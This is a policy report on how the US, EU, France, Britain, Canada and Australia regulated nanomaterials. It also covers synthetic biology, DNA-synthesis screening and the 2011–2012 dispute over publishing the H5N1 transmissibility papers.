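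A company that made several versions of a nanomaterial sometimes had to report each one. A version with a different shape or coating counted as separate. Otherwise, it was separate only if it met all of these conditions:

- The company had changed its process in order to change the material's size or properties.
- The average particle size had shifted by more than seven times the standard deviation of the measurements, which is a gauge of how widely they vary.
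- At least one of four other properties had shifted by more than seven standard deviations. These were surface area for a given mass or volume, electrical charge near the surface, reactivity with living systems, and how stable the particles remained when dispersed.

EPA gave the example of a material with a surface area of 50 square metres per gram and a standard deviation of 5. To require a new report, a new version would need to reach 85, which is seven standard deviations higher. This threshold meant companies didn't have to file a report every time a batch varied slightly, but it was very high for particle size. If particles averaged 20 nanometres with a standard deviation of 2, the average would have to change by more than 14 nanometres. EPA had originally proposed a threshold of 10%, or 2 nanometres in this case. Experts had told GAO that a change of that size might affect toxicity.

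Each report had to cover the material's identity and uses, how much the company made and how, who might be exposed, and any existing studies of its health or environmental effects. EPA also asked for details such as the particles' shape and surface charge, measurements of workers' exposure, and the reasons for choosing particular protective equipment. Companies had to report only what they knew or could reasonably find out. The rule did not require testing, so a report would contain no toxicity data if nobody had studied the material's toxicity.

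EPA changed several of the exemptions after the public comments. It had planned to exclude zinc oxide and nanoscale clays, but the final rule covered them. It also raised the annual sales limit for the small-company exemption from $4 million to $11 million. GAO had warned in 2010 that such an exemption could leave out many start-ups developing nanomaterials. EPA dropped a standard used in other reporting rules that would have exempted companies with sales below $40 million if they made no more than 100,000 pounds of a chemical at a site. Few nanomaterials would have exceeded that amount.

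### What EPA received

Companies sent far fewer reports than EPA had expected. In 2017 the agency estimated that, after the first year, industry would spend about 40,100 hours and $3.1 million a year to comply. *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, EPA's 2024 request to renew the rule's paperwork approval, put the figures at 959 hours and about $69,000. Only 37 companies had reported since 2017. EPA had deliberately made its first estimate high, but caution alone is unlikely to explain a roughly fortyfold difference.

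EPA had received 90 notifications by May 2025, only one of them in the previous 12 months, according to *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials and Advanced Materials* (2026), a survey of governments by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Most were for metals or metal oxides.

The compulsory rule produced reports on fewer nanomaterials than the voluntary programme that EPA had considered a failure. The comparison is not quite fair, because companies did not have to repeat information they had already sent to the voluntary programme or in a new-chemical notice since 2005. Small companies and materials without novel properties were also exempt. Even so, the total is far below the roughly 1,300 nanomaterials that EPA's 2009 estimate implied. That estimate may have been much too high, the exemptions may have excluded most of the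 market, or some companies may not have complied.

GAO had recommended that EPA use its TSCA powers to collect data and require tests. GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented after EPA's 2017 rule, even though the rule required no tests.

The reporting rule remains in force in 2026. EPA also still reviews new chemicals. From 2005 to mid-2025 it received almost 300 notices for nanomaterials, about 15 a year. In mid-2025 it was considering six more, for carbon nanotubes and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. EPA still has limited data for judging these materials, so its orders and SNURs usually require protective equipment for workers and forbid direct releases to air and surface water. The public cannot always tell which rules cover nanomaterials, because companies can claim that information as confidential.

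### Pesticides and nanosilver

EPA had a stronger position under pesticide law. Before registering a pesticide, it had to determine that the product would work without unreasonable harm to the environment, and it could require the data it needed to decide.

These powers were of limited use if EPA did not know that a product contained nanomaterials. Its guidelines did not require companies to disclose this, and officials admitted to GAO that since 2007 they had unknowingly registered at least one pesticide containing nanomaterials. Environmental and consumer groups had identified 260 products on the market that claimed to contain nanoscale silver, which kills microbes, and wanted EPA to regulate them as pesticides.

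EPA did act against some companies that made claims about germs. In 2008 it fined IOGEAR, a seller of computer accessories, $208,000 for claiming that coatings on its keyboards and mice eliminated pathogens. In 2010 it fined Kinetic Solutions more than $80,000 over a "nano silver" filter that the company advertised as controlling 650 types of bacteria. Neither company had registered its products. Bloomberg Law still judged EPA's enforcement limited, given how many products the agency believed companies should have registered.

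AGS-20, a silver-based textile preservative made by the Swiss company HeiQ Materials, was the first pesticide that EPA proposed to register knowing it contained a nanomaterial. EPA's outside scientific advisers had told it in 2009 that nanosilver might behave differently from ordinary silver and needed separate testing. In August 2010 the agency nevertheless proposed a conditional registration, which would let HeiQ sell the product while it carried out further studies, including on toxicity and whether silver leached out of treated fabric.

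EPA argued that using AGS-20 while the company finished testing it would not cause unreasonable harm. It also cited fairness between competitors, international trade and the promotion of innovation as reasons for approval. Conditional registration narrowed the difference between pesticide law and TSCA, since it allowed a product to go on sale before testing was complete. Bloomberg Law described AGS-20 as registered in August 2011, but EPA told its inspectors later that year that it had not made a final decision.

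In June 2011 EPA proposed a general policy for nanoscale pesticides. It would treat an application as one for a new ingredient if the product contained a nanoscale material, even if EPA had already registered the ordinary form. The molecular identity test, by contrast, did not treat the nanoscale form of an existing substance as new. EPA received 159 submissions, three of which contained a total of 12,895 letters, and most commenters supported the proposal. EPA sent a final version for White House review by late 2011 but later dropped the general policy.

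EPA instead used its existing powers case by case. In February 2012 it ordered every company with a registered silver-based pesticide to measure the size of the silver particles. Applicants for new registrations had to provide enough information about silver and certain other metals for EPA to tell whether they were nanoscale. This approach was less predictable for companies than a published policy, and it focused on materials EPA already knew to look for. But the silver order came less than two years after GAO's review, while the TSCA reporting rule took more than six and a half years. The order also made companies take measurements that the TSCA rule never required.

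### Pollution and waste

Under laws on air, water and waste, EPA largely did not have to decide whether a nanomaterial was a new substance, because those laws defined pollutants by their effects. EPA could list a nanomaterial as a hazardous air pollutant if it could show that the material threatened health. But the particles were hard to find, and many rules applied only above a certain weight. Companies had to report their stocks of an extremely hazardous substance at 500 pounds, and of other hazardous chemicals at 10,000 pounds. EPA had lowered the threshold to one pound for some substances, but by 2010 it had not done so for any nanomaterial.

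GAO suggested that EPA use the Clean Water Act to ask factories what nanomaterials they might be discharging, even if the agency could not yet measure them. In its 2014 review of industrial wastewater, EPA began collecting information on how companies made, used and released silver materials. It still had no way to measure nanomaterials in wastewater.

### Food, drugs and cosmetics

FDA's powers varied greatly between products. In 2007 its nanotechnology task force recommended that the agency advise companies on products containing nanomaterials. FDA published draft guidance almost four years later, in June 2011. The draft listed two main questions: whether a product had nanoscale dimensions, and whether it had chemical or biological effects because of those dimensions. Companies could use it to judge when to start thinking about the safety and regulatory status of their products, but it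 did not explain how nanomaterials would change the requirements.

The law in 2011, as Bloomberg Law described it, appears below with the rules for other household goods, which came under the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

| Product | What the company had to do before sale | Main weakness for nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Submit extensive health and safety data | FDA had not said what extra data a nanomaterial required |
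| Food additives | Obtain FDA's approval for a new additive | A company might already be using a nanoscale version of an approved additive |
| Dietary supplements | Send safety information about a new ingredient, but not wait for approval | A company might not regard the nanoscale version as new |
| Cosmetics | Support the product's safety with evidence, or carry a warning label; no approval | FDA generally had to show that a product was harmful before acting against it |
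| Other household goods | No registration | A company had to report a serious danger only once it had information about one |

Food additives and supplements raised the same problem as titanium dioxide under TSCA. A company could replace an ingredient with a version made of much smaller particles and assume that the ordinary version's earlier approval or long use also covered the new one. FDA could have asked companies for data on these substitutions, as its task force had recommended, but it had not done so by August 2011.

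Cosmetics had the weakest controls of the products FDA oversaw, although people put them directly on their skin. The risk this posed was unclear. Officials at the National Institutes of Health said several studies had found that nanomaterials barely penetrated undamaged skin, but there were concerns about damaged skin. Some experts thought sunscreens containing nanomaterials were still a reasonable choice, given the known dangers of sunlight.

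The International Center for Technology Assessment petitioned FDA to regulate nanoscale zinc oxide and titanium dioxide as new drugs, a stricter category. In January 2010 several senators, partly frustrated with the agency's pace, introduced a bill to set up a nanotechnology programme at FDA, but Congress did not pass it.

### The workplace

Workers faced some of the greatest risks because they could inhale loose particles not yet sealed into a product. EPA officials told GAO that exposure at work was a particular concern. Some carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos fibres, and researchers were asking whether they might cause the same cancer, mesothelioma.

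The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommends limiting workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes to one microgram per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours. Employers do not have to follow this recommendation, because a separate agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, sets the binding limits. NIOSH also found that nobody had fully measured workers' exposure, and called for data on whether protective measures worked.

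A recommended limit can still be useful. Researchers in Austria recently used one to judge whether recycling lithium-ion batteries that contain nanotubes would endanger workers. Concentrations were below the limit when they shredded batteries in a laboratory, but they still needed measurements from full-scale recycling plants.

EPA could require some worker protections under TSCA. Its orders for new nanomaterials required companies to provide equipment such as impervious gloves and NIOSH-approved respirators. But EPA issued these orders when it reviewed new chemicals, so they depended on the molecular identity test. An order might require a respirator for a worker handling a new kind of carbon nanotube, but TSCA gave no such protection to one handling nanoscale titanium dioxide, because the ordinary form was already on the inventory.

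## What Europe, Britain, Canada and Australia did about nanomaterials

Australia, Canada and the European Union had the same trouble with existing chemicals that EPA had with titanium dioxide. GAO found that companies in Australia could sell a nanoscale version of a chemical already on the national inventory without telling the regulator. Canada assessed a nanomaterial as new only if it was missing from the national list or had a different molecular structure from the ordinary form. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, applied to every form of a substance, but companies did not have to specify which forms they were registering. The EU and France went furthest in trying to fix this, with a legal definition, labels and a compulsory register.

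### The European Parliament's demands

In 2009 the European Parliament's environment committee called for a "no data, no market" principle, under which companies could not sell products containing nanomaterials without safety data. The full Parliament was more cautious, and on 24 April it voted by 362 to 4 for a replacement text from five political groups. According to the European Parliament's *Regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*, the new text called on the European Commission to review all relevant laws within two years "to ensure safety" and omitted the phrase "no data, no market".

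Members still rejected the Commission's view that existing law covered the risks in principle. They argued that a law could not deal with risks that nobody had the data or methods to assess. They also asked for a scientific definition of nanomaterials, a public inventory by June 2011 of those on the European market, and the word "nano" beside such ingredients on product labels.

The European Commission replied in July 2009 with its *Follow-up to the European Parliament resolution on regulatory aspects of nanomaterials*. It agreed to develop a definition of nanomaterials and promised to report in 2011 on both the law and the market. It thought labels should warn of hazards, and said only that it would look further at labelling every nanomaterial. The promised review came out in October 2012.

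In a 2009 cable published by WikiLeaks, American diplomats in Brussels urged Washington to work with European regulators early, before differences between American and European rules became barriers to trade. The White House committee on emerging technologies later shared this concern.

### Counting particles or weighing them

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* defines a nanomaterial as a material in which at least 50% of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more external dimensions. The particles can be natural, accidental or manufactured, loose or stuck together, and harmful or harmless. Four months earlier, the White House had declined to define nanomaterials by size alone.

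Counting particles can give a very different result from weighing them. Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of 20-nanometre and 200-nanometre spheres made of the same substance. A sphere's weight is proportional to the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs 1,000 times as much as a small one. The small spheres are therefore 50% of the particles but only about 0.1% of the weight. The powder is a nanomaterial under the EU definition, but it would fall outside EPA's 2017 reporting rule, which has a threshold of 1% by weight.

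The EU definition excludes some materials that meet EPA's size test. If 10% of the particles in another powder are 90 nanometres across and the rest are 110, the smaller ones make up about 5.7% of the weight. That is enough for EPA's test, but 10% of the particles is far too few for the EU's.

The Commission chose to count particles rather than weigh them because its scientific advisers had pointed out that a small fraction of a material's weight may contain most of its particles. Neither count nor weight tracks surface area, which may be a better guide to toxicity. In the first powder, the small spheres have about 1% of the total surface area, a share that counting overstates and weighing understates.

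The advisers had suggested a much lower threshold of 0.15% of particles. The Commission decided that this would cover too many common materials, and it acknowledged that there was no clear scientific basis for any particular figure. It allowed lawmakers to use a threshold between 1% and 50% where there were special concerns about health, safety, the environment or competitiveness. The upper limit of 100 nanometres was also a convention unsupported by scientific evidence.

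There was also a simpler test for some dry powders, which qualified as nanomaterials if they had more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre. That is the surface-to-volume ratio of a sphere 100 nanometres in diameter (6/*d*, where *d* is the diameter). However, a company could not use a low surface area to show that its product was not a nanomaterial.

The recommendation was not binding until lawmakers wrote it into particular laws, which they did unevenly. The EU's 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides, copied the 50% threshold. The cosmetics law, which predated the definition, covered only intentionally manufactured materials that either did not dissolve or persisted in the body, according to BfR, Germany's risk assessment institute. The same ingredient could therefore count as a nanomaterial in one product but not in another.

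### Whether REACH was enough

REACH generally required a company to register a chemical once it made or imported at least one tonne a year, and to show that people could use it safely. Parliament had asked the Commission to consider creating a simplified registration for nanomaterials below one tonne and treating all nanomaterials as new substances.

The European Commission's *Second Regulatory Review on Nanomaterials* (2012) rejected both ideas for the time being. Officials argued that companies made most of the nanomaterials under scientific debate in quantities above one tonne. The rest went mainly into catalysts, or into solid products and equipment from which little was likely to escape. Like other chemicals, some nanomaterials were toxic and some were not, so the Commission wanted to assess them case by case. It called REACH the "best possible framework" for managing their risks.

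The Commission's own figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. By February 2012 only seven registrations had marked "nanomaterial" as the form of the substance. Marking it was voluntary, and a further search found more registrations that covered nanomaterials. But many companies that registered substances known to have nanoscale forms had not made clear whether their safety data applied to those forms. Officials could receive tests on a coarse powder without knowing whether the results held for a fine one. The Commission blamed vague wording in the law's annexes and a lack of detailed guidance, and planned to change some of the annexes.

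Consumer and other campaign groups protested in a letter to the commissioners, published by BEUC (2012), the European consumers' organisation. They accused the Commission of contradicting the review's accompanying staff paper, which had acknowledged possible risks and weaknesses in REACH. The critics had a point about the data, but "best possible framework" can still be defended as a judgment about which law to amend, and the EU did eventually amend REACH. Since January 2020, more than seven years after the review, companies registering a substance have had to give specific information on its nanoscale forms. That delay makes EPA's delays look less unusual.

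### Labels and approvals for consumer products

EU law was stricter on products that people ate or put on their skin. The cosmetics regulation, published in November 2009, took effect in July 2013. Companies selling cosmetics had to print "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanoscale ingredient. They also had to notify regulators of products containing these ingredients and give them safety information, including for products already on sale. The regulation required the Commission to publish a catalogue of nanomaterials used in cosmetics.

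Since January 2010, the European Union had required a company that changed the particle size of an approved food additive to get a new approval before selling it. American food law still lacked such a requirement.

Labels followed for biocides in September 2013 and for food in December 2014. Shoppers could use the labels to avoid nanomaterials, but not to learn whether a given one was dangerous. The safety reviews were more substantial. By October 2012 an EU scientific committee had approved one nanoscale sunscreen ingredient and was completing its assessment of three others.

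The Commission had much less to report on the environment. EU laws on air, water and waste covered nanomaterials in principle, but none yet had specific provisions for them, and nobody had tested the coverage in practice. Exposure data were scarce, and removing such small particles from waste would be technically difficult.

### France's compulsory register

France became the first European country to make companies declare their nanomaterials, according to *France sets requirements for nanoparticles* (2013), a news report from that January. The duty applied to anyone who made, imported or distributed more than 100 grams of a substance in a year, one ten-thousandth of the REACH threshold. The register, called R-Nano, works like this:

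1. By 1 May each year, a manufacturer or importer declares each substance it handled the year before, with its identity, quantity and uses. France used the EU's 50% definition, but only for materials made intentionally at the nanoscale.
2. The website issues a number for the declaration, which the supplier passes to its business customers.
3. A distributor files its own declaration and can enter the supplier's number in place of the technical details. It sees the chemical's name but not the rest.
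4. The chain continues to the last professional user. Shops selling to the public do not have to report those sales.
5. The environment ministry publishes the names and uses of the substances. Quantities and customers' identities are automatically confidential, although the ministry releases totals.

The first returns, for 2012, included 3,409 declarations covering 494,462 tonnes of nanomaterials, according to the ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026). French companies and other bodies filed 2,776 of the declarations, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The rest came from foreign suppliers, who could report voluntarily to help their French customers. Cosmetics and personal care products were the third most common use, accounting for 6.1% of reported uses, according to Premium Beauty News.

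The Commission estimated in 2012 that the world market for nanomaterials was about 11 million tonnes a year, of which carbon black, used for decades in tyres and pigments, made up about 85% and amorphous silica another 12%. The total was so large mostly because the definition of a nanomaterial was broad. Carbon nanotubes and nanosilver made up only a tiny share of it.

Many of the first declarations were poor. In February 2014 the French deputy Marietta Karamanli complained in *Question écrite n° 48935* that 41% of the 2,776 usable declarations did not identify the substance chemically. The government replied that it had identified 243 categories of substance from their standard registry numbers and another 179 substances from the names companies had entered. Some of the newest materials had no registry number, but some companies had left out a number they were required to give.

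The quality of the declarations remained low for years. *Nanomaterials*, a review by ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, examined 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017. It found that 90% of the data on properties such as size and surface charge were unusable, and that only 10% of declarations gave correct information on use. ANSES blamed much of this on its initial decision to let companies answer that information was unavailable.

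In 2022 ANSES removed that option for some companies at the top of the supply chain and took "not applicable" off the lists of uses. The 2025 report still lists what companies typed under "other" when asked what kind of article their substance went into, including "chocolate", "coffin", "Xxxxx" and dozens of spellings of "not applicable".

Even so, mandatory reporting plainly produced more information than voluntary reporting. About 670 French organisations reported in the first year and 1,490 in the second, whereas 31 companies and associations took part in EPA's voluntary programme, in a much larger economy. Comparing the number of declarations would be misleading, because several companies may declare the same material as it passes down the supply chain. But the first year's declarations covered roughly 400 identifiable substances, compared with 132 nanomaterials in the American programme.

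Compulsion was only part of the reason, since EPA's 2017 rule was also compulsory but brought in just 90 notifications. EPA generally required a single report, and only on materials with novel properties, while France required one every year and had no such condition. A French company also had a practical reason to comply, because its customers needed its declaration number for their own returns.

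### Britain

Britain tried a voluntary scheme in 2006, two years before the United States. Officials asked manufacturers, importers and users about "free" nanomaterials, meaning those not enclosed in another material, because these were more likely to reach the environment. They wanted details of size, shape, uses and any known toxicity. By July 2007 they had received nine replies.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, an independent advisory body that the government later closed, published *Novel Materials in the Environment* in 2008. The commission had found no evidence that manufactured nanomaterials had yet harmed people or the environment, and it opposed a general moratorium. But it was concerned that new materials were reaching the market faster than anyone could test them. It thought regulators should focus on what a material does rather than just its size, and it wanted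 to make reporting mandatory for companies.

According to GAO, official reviews of British law found the rules broadly sufficient, but noted that some nanomaterials could escape controls that applied only above a certain weight. The reviews also warned that a product might be judged safe for the consumer without anyone considering what happened when it was thrown away. In June 2009 the government accepted that it might need to adjust the system.

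In January 2010 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee published *Nanotechnologies and Food*. The report criticised food companies for being secretive about their research, which the committee thought might provoke the public reaction they feared. The committee recommended a public list of foods and packaging containing nanomaterials, but did not favour blanket labelling. It also recommended a confidential database to which companies would have to report what they were developing. The database would have given the regulator earlier warning than the French register, which applies only once a company is handling a material in some quantity.

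As an EU member, Britain applied the European rules on cosmetics, food and chemicals, which brought the main changes for British companies. It did not set up its own general compulsory register of nanomaterials.

### Canada and Australia

Canada intended to skip the voluntary stage. In 2009 officials planned a single compulsory survey of every company that made or imported more than 1 kilogram of a nanomaterial. Companies would report the material's identity, quantity and uses, and any information they already had on its toxicity. The government would use the answers to decide what rules it needed. Officials had hoped to begin that spring, but at the time of GAO's May 2010 review they could not predict a start date.

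The survey finally went out in 2015. It covered 206 nanoscale versions of chemicals already on the national list, and companies had to respond if they had made or imported more than 100 kilograms of one in 2014. That threshold was 100 times the one first proposed and 1,000 times France's.

Canada had announced in 2007 that its ordinary notification rules for new chemicals applied to nanomaterials. This approach was close to EPA's and left out nanoscale titanium dioxide for the same reason.

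Australia's regulator twice asked companies to volunteer information about nanomaterials. The first request, in 2006, produced information on 21 types of nanomaterial, of which 17 were available for commercial use. Most were metal oxides for products such as coatings and cosmetics. The regulator did not ask about toxicity that time. In 2008 it asked companies what toxicity data they held, but did not require them to hand over the data or carry out new tests.

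Australia then tightened its rules for new chemicals without a new act of parliament. From January 2011, nanomaterials that counted as new lost certain exemptions for small quantities and low-risk chemicals, so companies had to submit them for assessment. The regulator had also proposed the same assessment for nanoscale versions of existing chemicals, but the 2011 change did not cover them.

### The OECD's testing programme

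Governments needed test results whichever rules they chose, and it would have been wasteful for each country to test every material itself. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, set up a working party on manufactured nanomaterials in 2006. In 2007 the working party began a programme to test 14 representative materials, including fullerenes, carbon nanotubes, silver and titanium dioxide. It later revised the list to 13.

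The OECD left the testing to countries, which volunteered to sponsor a material and arranged the tests with help from companies and other governments. For instance, Japan and the United States led the work on fullerenes and carbon nanotubes, and France and Germany led the work on titanium dioxide. The sponsors were to examine each material's physical properties, its behaviour in the environment and its toxicity.

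In October 2012 the European Commission described the first phase of the OECD programme as well advanced but unfinished. The OECD published most of the results in 2015, about eight years after the programme began. Many of the products that prompted the programme had been on sale for a decade by then.

The OECD's work on nanomaterials mainly produced knowledge about how to test them. In 2013 it recommended that its members regulate nanomaterials under their existing chemicals laws, adapted where necessary, because most standard test methods were suitable or could be modified. Common methods helped regulators accept one another's data but did not establish which nanomaterials were safe. Results for one form of titanium dioxide might not apply to another with a different size or coating.

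### More oversight or only more reporting?

The EU had more oversight of nanomaterials in food and cosmetics than the United States did, if oversight includes acting on information as well as collecting it. EU law required companies to submit information on nanoscale ingredients, and scientific committees used that information to decide whether some of the ingredients were safe. The FDA had no comparable requirement for cosmetics.

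The EU was not ahead on industrial chemicals. When EPA issued its 2008 orders on carbon nanotubes, REACH did not require companies to state clearly that they were registering a nanomaterial. Canada and Australia reviewed new nanomaterials much as EPA did and had similar gaps for existing ones. Some American state and local governments were also ahead of US allies. Berkeley, California, required companies to disclose nanomaterials starting in December 2006. The state of California required information on carbon nanotubes by January 2010, received 22 responses, and published the names of companies that had not replied.

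France is the clearest case of more reporting without much more action. The law allows the government to ask anyone who files a declaration for data on toxicity and exposure. By January 2026, after 13 annual rounds of declarations, the government had never used this power.

Labels and registers may have changed little. The declared tonnage fell by 31% between the first returns and those of 2025, but there is no evidence that the register caused the fall, and companies may have corrected their figures. In 2012 the Commission argued that the known risks did not justify collecting information on every product containing nanomaterials, and that existing safety laws could deal with any new dangers.

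French public health bodies have made some use of the register, requesting its data more than 28 times for work that includes studies of building workers' exposure to titanium dioxide. ANSES's *Exploitation des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) found that the declarations now describe the substances in detail but remain patchy on how people use them and who is exposed. A regulator would need that missing information to act, so the sceptic is largely right about the first decade. The problem was more with what France asked for and how it used the answers than with the idea of a register.

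Norway, Denmark, Belgium and Sweden also set up registers. The Commission decided against one for the whole EU and instead funded a website that gathers existing information.

### The revised definition and the rules in 2026

The 2011 recommendation set a deadline of December 2014 for reviewing the definition. The review ran from 2013 to 2021, according to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). The 2022 recommendation keeps the 50% threshold but removes the option of a lower one, because officials wanted different laws to be more consistent.

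It also counts only solid particles, which excludes liposomes, the tiny fatty bubbles used to carry drugs and cosmetic ingredients. It replaces the old surface-area shortcut with a rule that a material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre is not a nanomaterial. Spheres 1,000 nanometres across have that ratio of surface to volume.

ANSES considers the new definition more restrictive and less flexible, and has warned that it could weaken protection. Its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026) examines how adopting the definition would affect the French register. Losing the lower threshold would change nothing immediately, because ANSES could not find any company that had used one. The agency was more concerned about a requirement that the particles inside a clump be "identifiable". Silica particles are hard to tell apart once fused, so companies might argue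 that they no longer had to declare silica.

In 2026 France still uses the 2011 definition, and the EU's laws on chemicals, cosmetics, biocides and new foods each have their own. The "nano" labels and the REACH requirements remain in force. Britain kept versions of both after leaving the EU.

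## Synthetic biology and research on dangerous pathogens

Officials overseeing research on dangerous pathogens had to worry about published results as well as products. The US government could step in when it funded the research, when scientists published it, or when someone sent materials or know-how abroad. Its strongest power was over funding, but until 2012 it had no regular process for using funding reviews to identify research that others might misuse.

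### The first cell with a synthetic genome

In May 2010, scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, a private research centre, announced that they had made a complete bacterial genome from chemicals and inserted it into a cell of a different species. The cell then reproduced with its new genome. Gutmann (2011) recalled in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* that within hours commentators were talking about a "Frankencell" and humans "creating life".

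President Obama gave the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues six months to review the field. Amy Gutmann, a political scientist and president of the University of Pennsylvania, chaired the 13-member commission, which heard from nearly three dozen experts at public meetings in three cities. Its report, *New Directions* (2010), came out that December. The report concluded that the scientists had not created life, because they had made a variant of an existing species' genome and still needed a living cell to put it in. It found the field capable of "significant but limited achievements posing limited risks".

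### Prudent vigilance

The commission set out five principles, which it meant to apply to other emerging technologies too:

- Public beneficence: seek the greatest benefit to the public and the least harm.
- Responsible stewardship: protect the environment and those who cannot represent themselves, such as children and future generations.
- Intellectual freedom and responsibility: leave scientists free to explore, but hold them morally accountable.
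- Democratic deliberation: debate decisions openly and with respect for opposing views.
- Justice and fairness: share the benefits and burdens of new technologies fairly.

The commission said responsible stewardship called for "prudent vigilance", which meant assessing risks and benefits before a project began and as the technology spread, and limiting its use when necessary. Intellectual freedom led to "regulatory parsimony", or no more oversight than justice, fairness, security and safety required. The commission also thought the possibility of misuse was generally not enough on its own to justify limiting research.

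All the commission's members opposed a moratorium, new federal regulations and a new oversight body. Gutmann said they had considered whether synthetic biology raised concerns novel or serious enough to need special restrictions, and had concluded that it did not yet. The most worrying risks lay in the future, and existing controls seemed adequate for the present ones. The commission saw no serious risk that amateurs would build a completely new organism. Restrictions could also prevent researchers from developing safeguards.

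This was a reasonable view of the field in 2010, but it depended on someone monitoring developments. The commission wanted the White House to coordinate the monitoring through existing agencies, and Gutmann told reporters that the commission was not proposing a new "czar", according to Scientific American's *US report sets ground rules for artificial life*. The commission asked for initial action on seven of its 18 recommendations within 18 months, or by about June 2012. One of the seven was a review of security and safety risks. If the review found serious unmanaged problems, the government was to consider compulsory rules for all researchers "regardless of funding sources", and possibly changes to export controls.

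Compulsory rules of that kind would have gone further than any of the dual-use policies the government later adopted. But the commission could only advise, and the White House did not have to carry out the reviews.

Fifty-eight environmental, public interest and religious groups objected to the report and called for strong federal oversight, according to BioEdge's *Synthetic biology report under fire*. They complained that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle, the idea that protection should not wait for proof of harm. They also thought it had examined environmental risks too lightly and relied too much on "suicide genes", which are meant to kill an engineered organism if it escapes. Friends of the Earth's *The President's Bioethics Commission Misses the Mark on Synthetic Biology* (2010), an article republished by an environmental group, calls prudent vigilance "a poor substitute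 for precaution" in its title. GMWatch's *U.S. Presidential Commission's recommendations on synthetic biology* (2010) notes, in a somewhat irritated tone, that the biotechnology industry's trade association welcomed the report.

Gutmann replied that some commentators had mistaken the report for "a pass on any restraint". She rejected an extreme form of precaution that would block progress until scientists had identified and neutralised every risk. Few technologies would pass that test, but the groups could want firmer oversight without going that far. Their criticism of suicide genes was also narrower than it appears from her reply. The commission had mentioned such genes only as one possible safeguard. It had also recommended a risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism outdoors, except in emergencies or when the organism was much like an approved product.

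### Screening orders for DNA

Two months before the commission reported, the government had chosen a voluntary approach to the risk that someone with no right to possess a dangerous pathogen might try to buy its genetic material instead. Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. Researchers had shown in 2002 that they could make poliovirus from chemicals, and in the mid-2000s private organisations began developing software to check orders, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

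The Department of Health and Human Services published guidance for companies that sell synthetic DNA on 13 October 2010. *Federal Guidance Helps Protect against Misuse of Synthetic DNA* (2010), the accompanying news release, describes the main steps, which were to check who the customer was and what the DNA encoded, make further enquiries if either raised concerns, and consult the government if necessary.

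The company compared the DNA with a large public database to see whether the closest match came from a listed pathogen or toxin. For American customers, the list was that of "select agents", which federal law already controlled. For foreign customers, the company also had to consider the Commerce Department's list of goods that may need an export licence, although the guidance created no new licensing duty.

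ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, confirms that following the guidance was voluntary and gives the government's reasons:

- The industry had acted responsibly and had asked for guidance itself.
- Existing regulations already covered DNA that could produce an infectious select-agent virus or an active toxin.
- Scientists did not understand the link between DNA sequences and disease well enough to write it fully into law.
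- Regulations took time to write and might soon need changing.
- American regulations would not bind companies in other countries.

Regulation was possible despite the scientific difficulty. Officials had avoided that difficulty in the guidance by using existing lists, and a compulsory rule could have used the same ones. Neither a rule nor the voluntary guidance would have bound foreign companies. ASPR also noted that the vast majority of suppliers already did similar checks. A rule would have required little change from them, while the guidance gave the government no power over the rest.

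### The dispute over the bird flu papers

A year later, work by two research groups tested the commission's view that possible misuse rarely justifies limiting science. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each modified H5N1, a bird flu virus that is highly dangerous to people. Their versions could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals this way.

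The government and the scientists then made a series of decisions:

1. Funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, paid for both studies, according to Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. It could have refused or set conditions, even for the Dutch group.
2. Submission. The groups sent their papers to the journals Science and Nature in October 2011, according to a press statement on the NSABB (2012), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The experiments were complete, so NIH could no longer prevent them by withholding money.
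3. Request to withhold. In December the board recommended that the journals leave out key details, as reported in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. The board only advised the government and could not order anyone to comply.
4. Voluntary pause. Leading flu researchers stopped this kind of work early in 2012. They did so by agreement among themselves, and 40 of them announced the end of the pause a year later, according to CIDRAP's *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*.
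5. International meeting. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought experts together to discuss the studies. It had no power over the journals, but the authors presented unpublished data there and then revised their papers.
6. Reversal. On 29 and 30 March the board met again. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further changes.
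7. Government decision. The HHS secretary accepted this advice on 20 April, as listed in NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. HHS could set the government's position, but publishing was up to the journals.
8. Publication. The editor of Nature had said that the journal would go ahead "subject to any outstanding regulatory or legal issues", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Both papers came out later in 2012.

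NIH had the most power before the experiments began, but no policy then required it to look for this kind of danger. By the time the board saw the papers, two laboratories already had the results, and the decision about publication rested largely with authors and editors.

### Why the board changed its mind

The board reversed its position partly because it had new versions of the papers, new information about how the virus was evolving in nature, and a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side.

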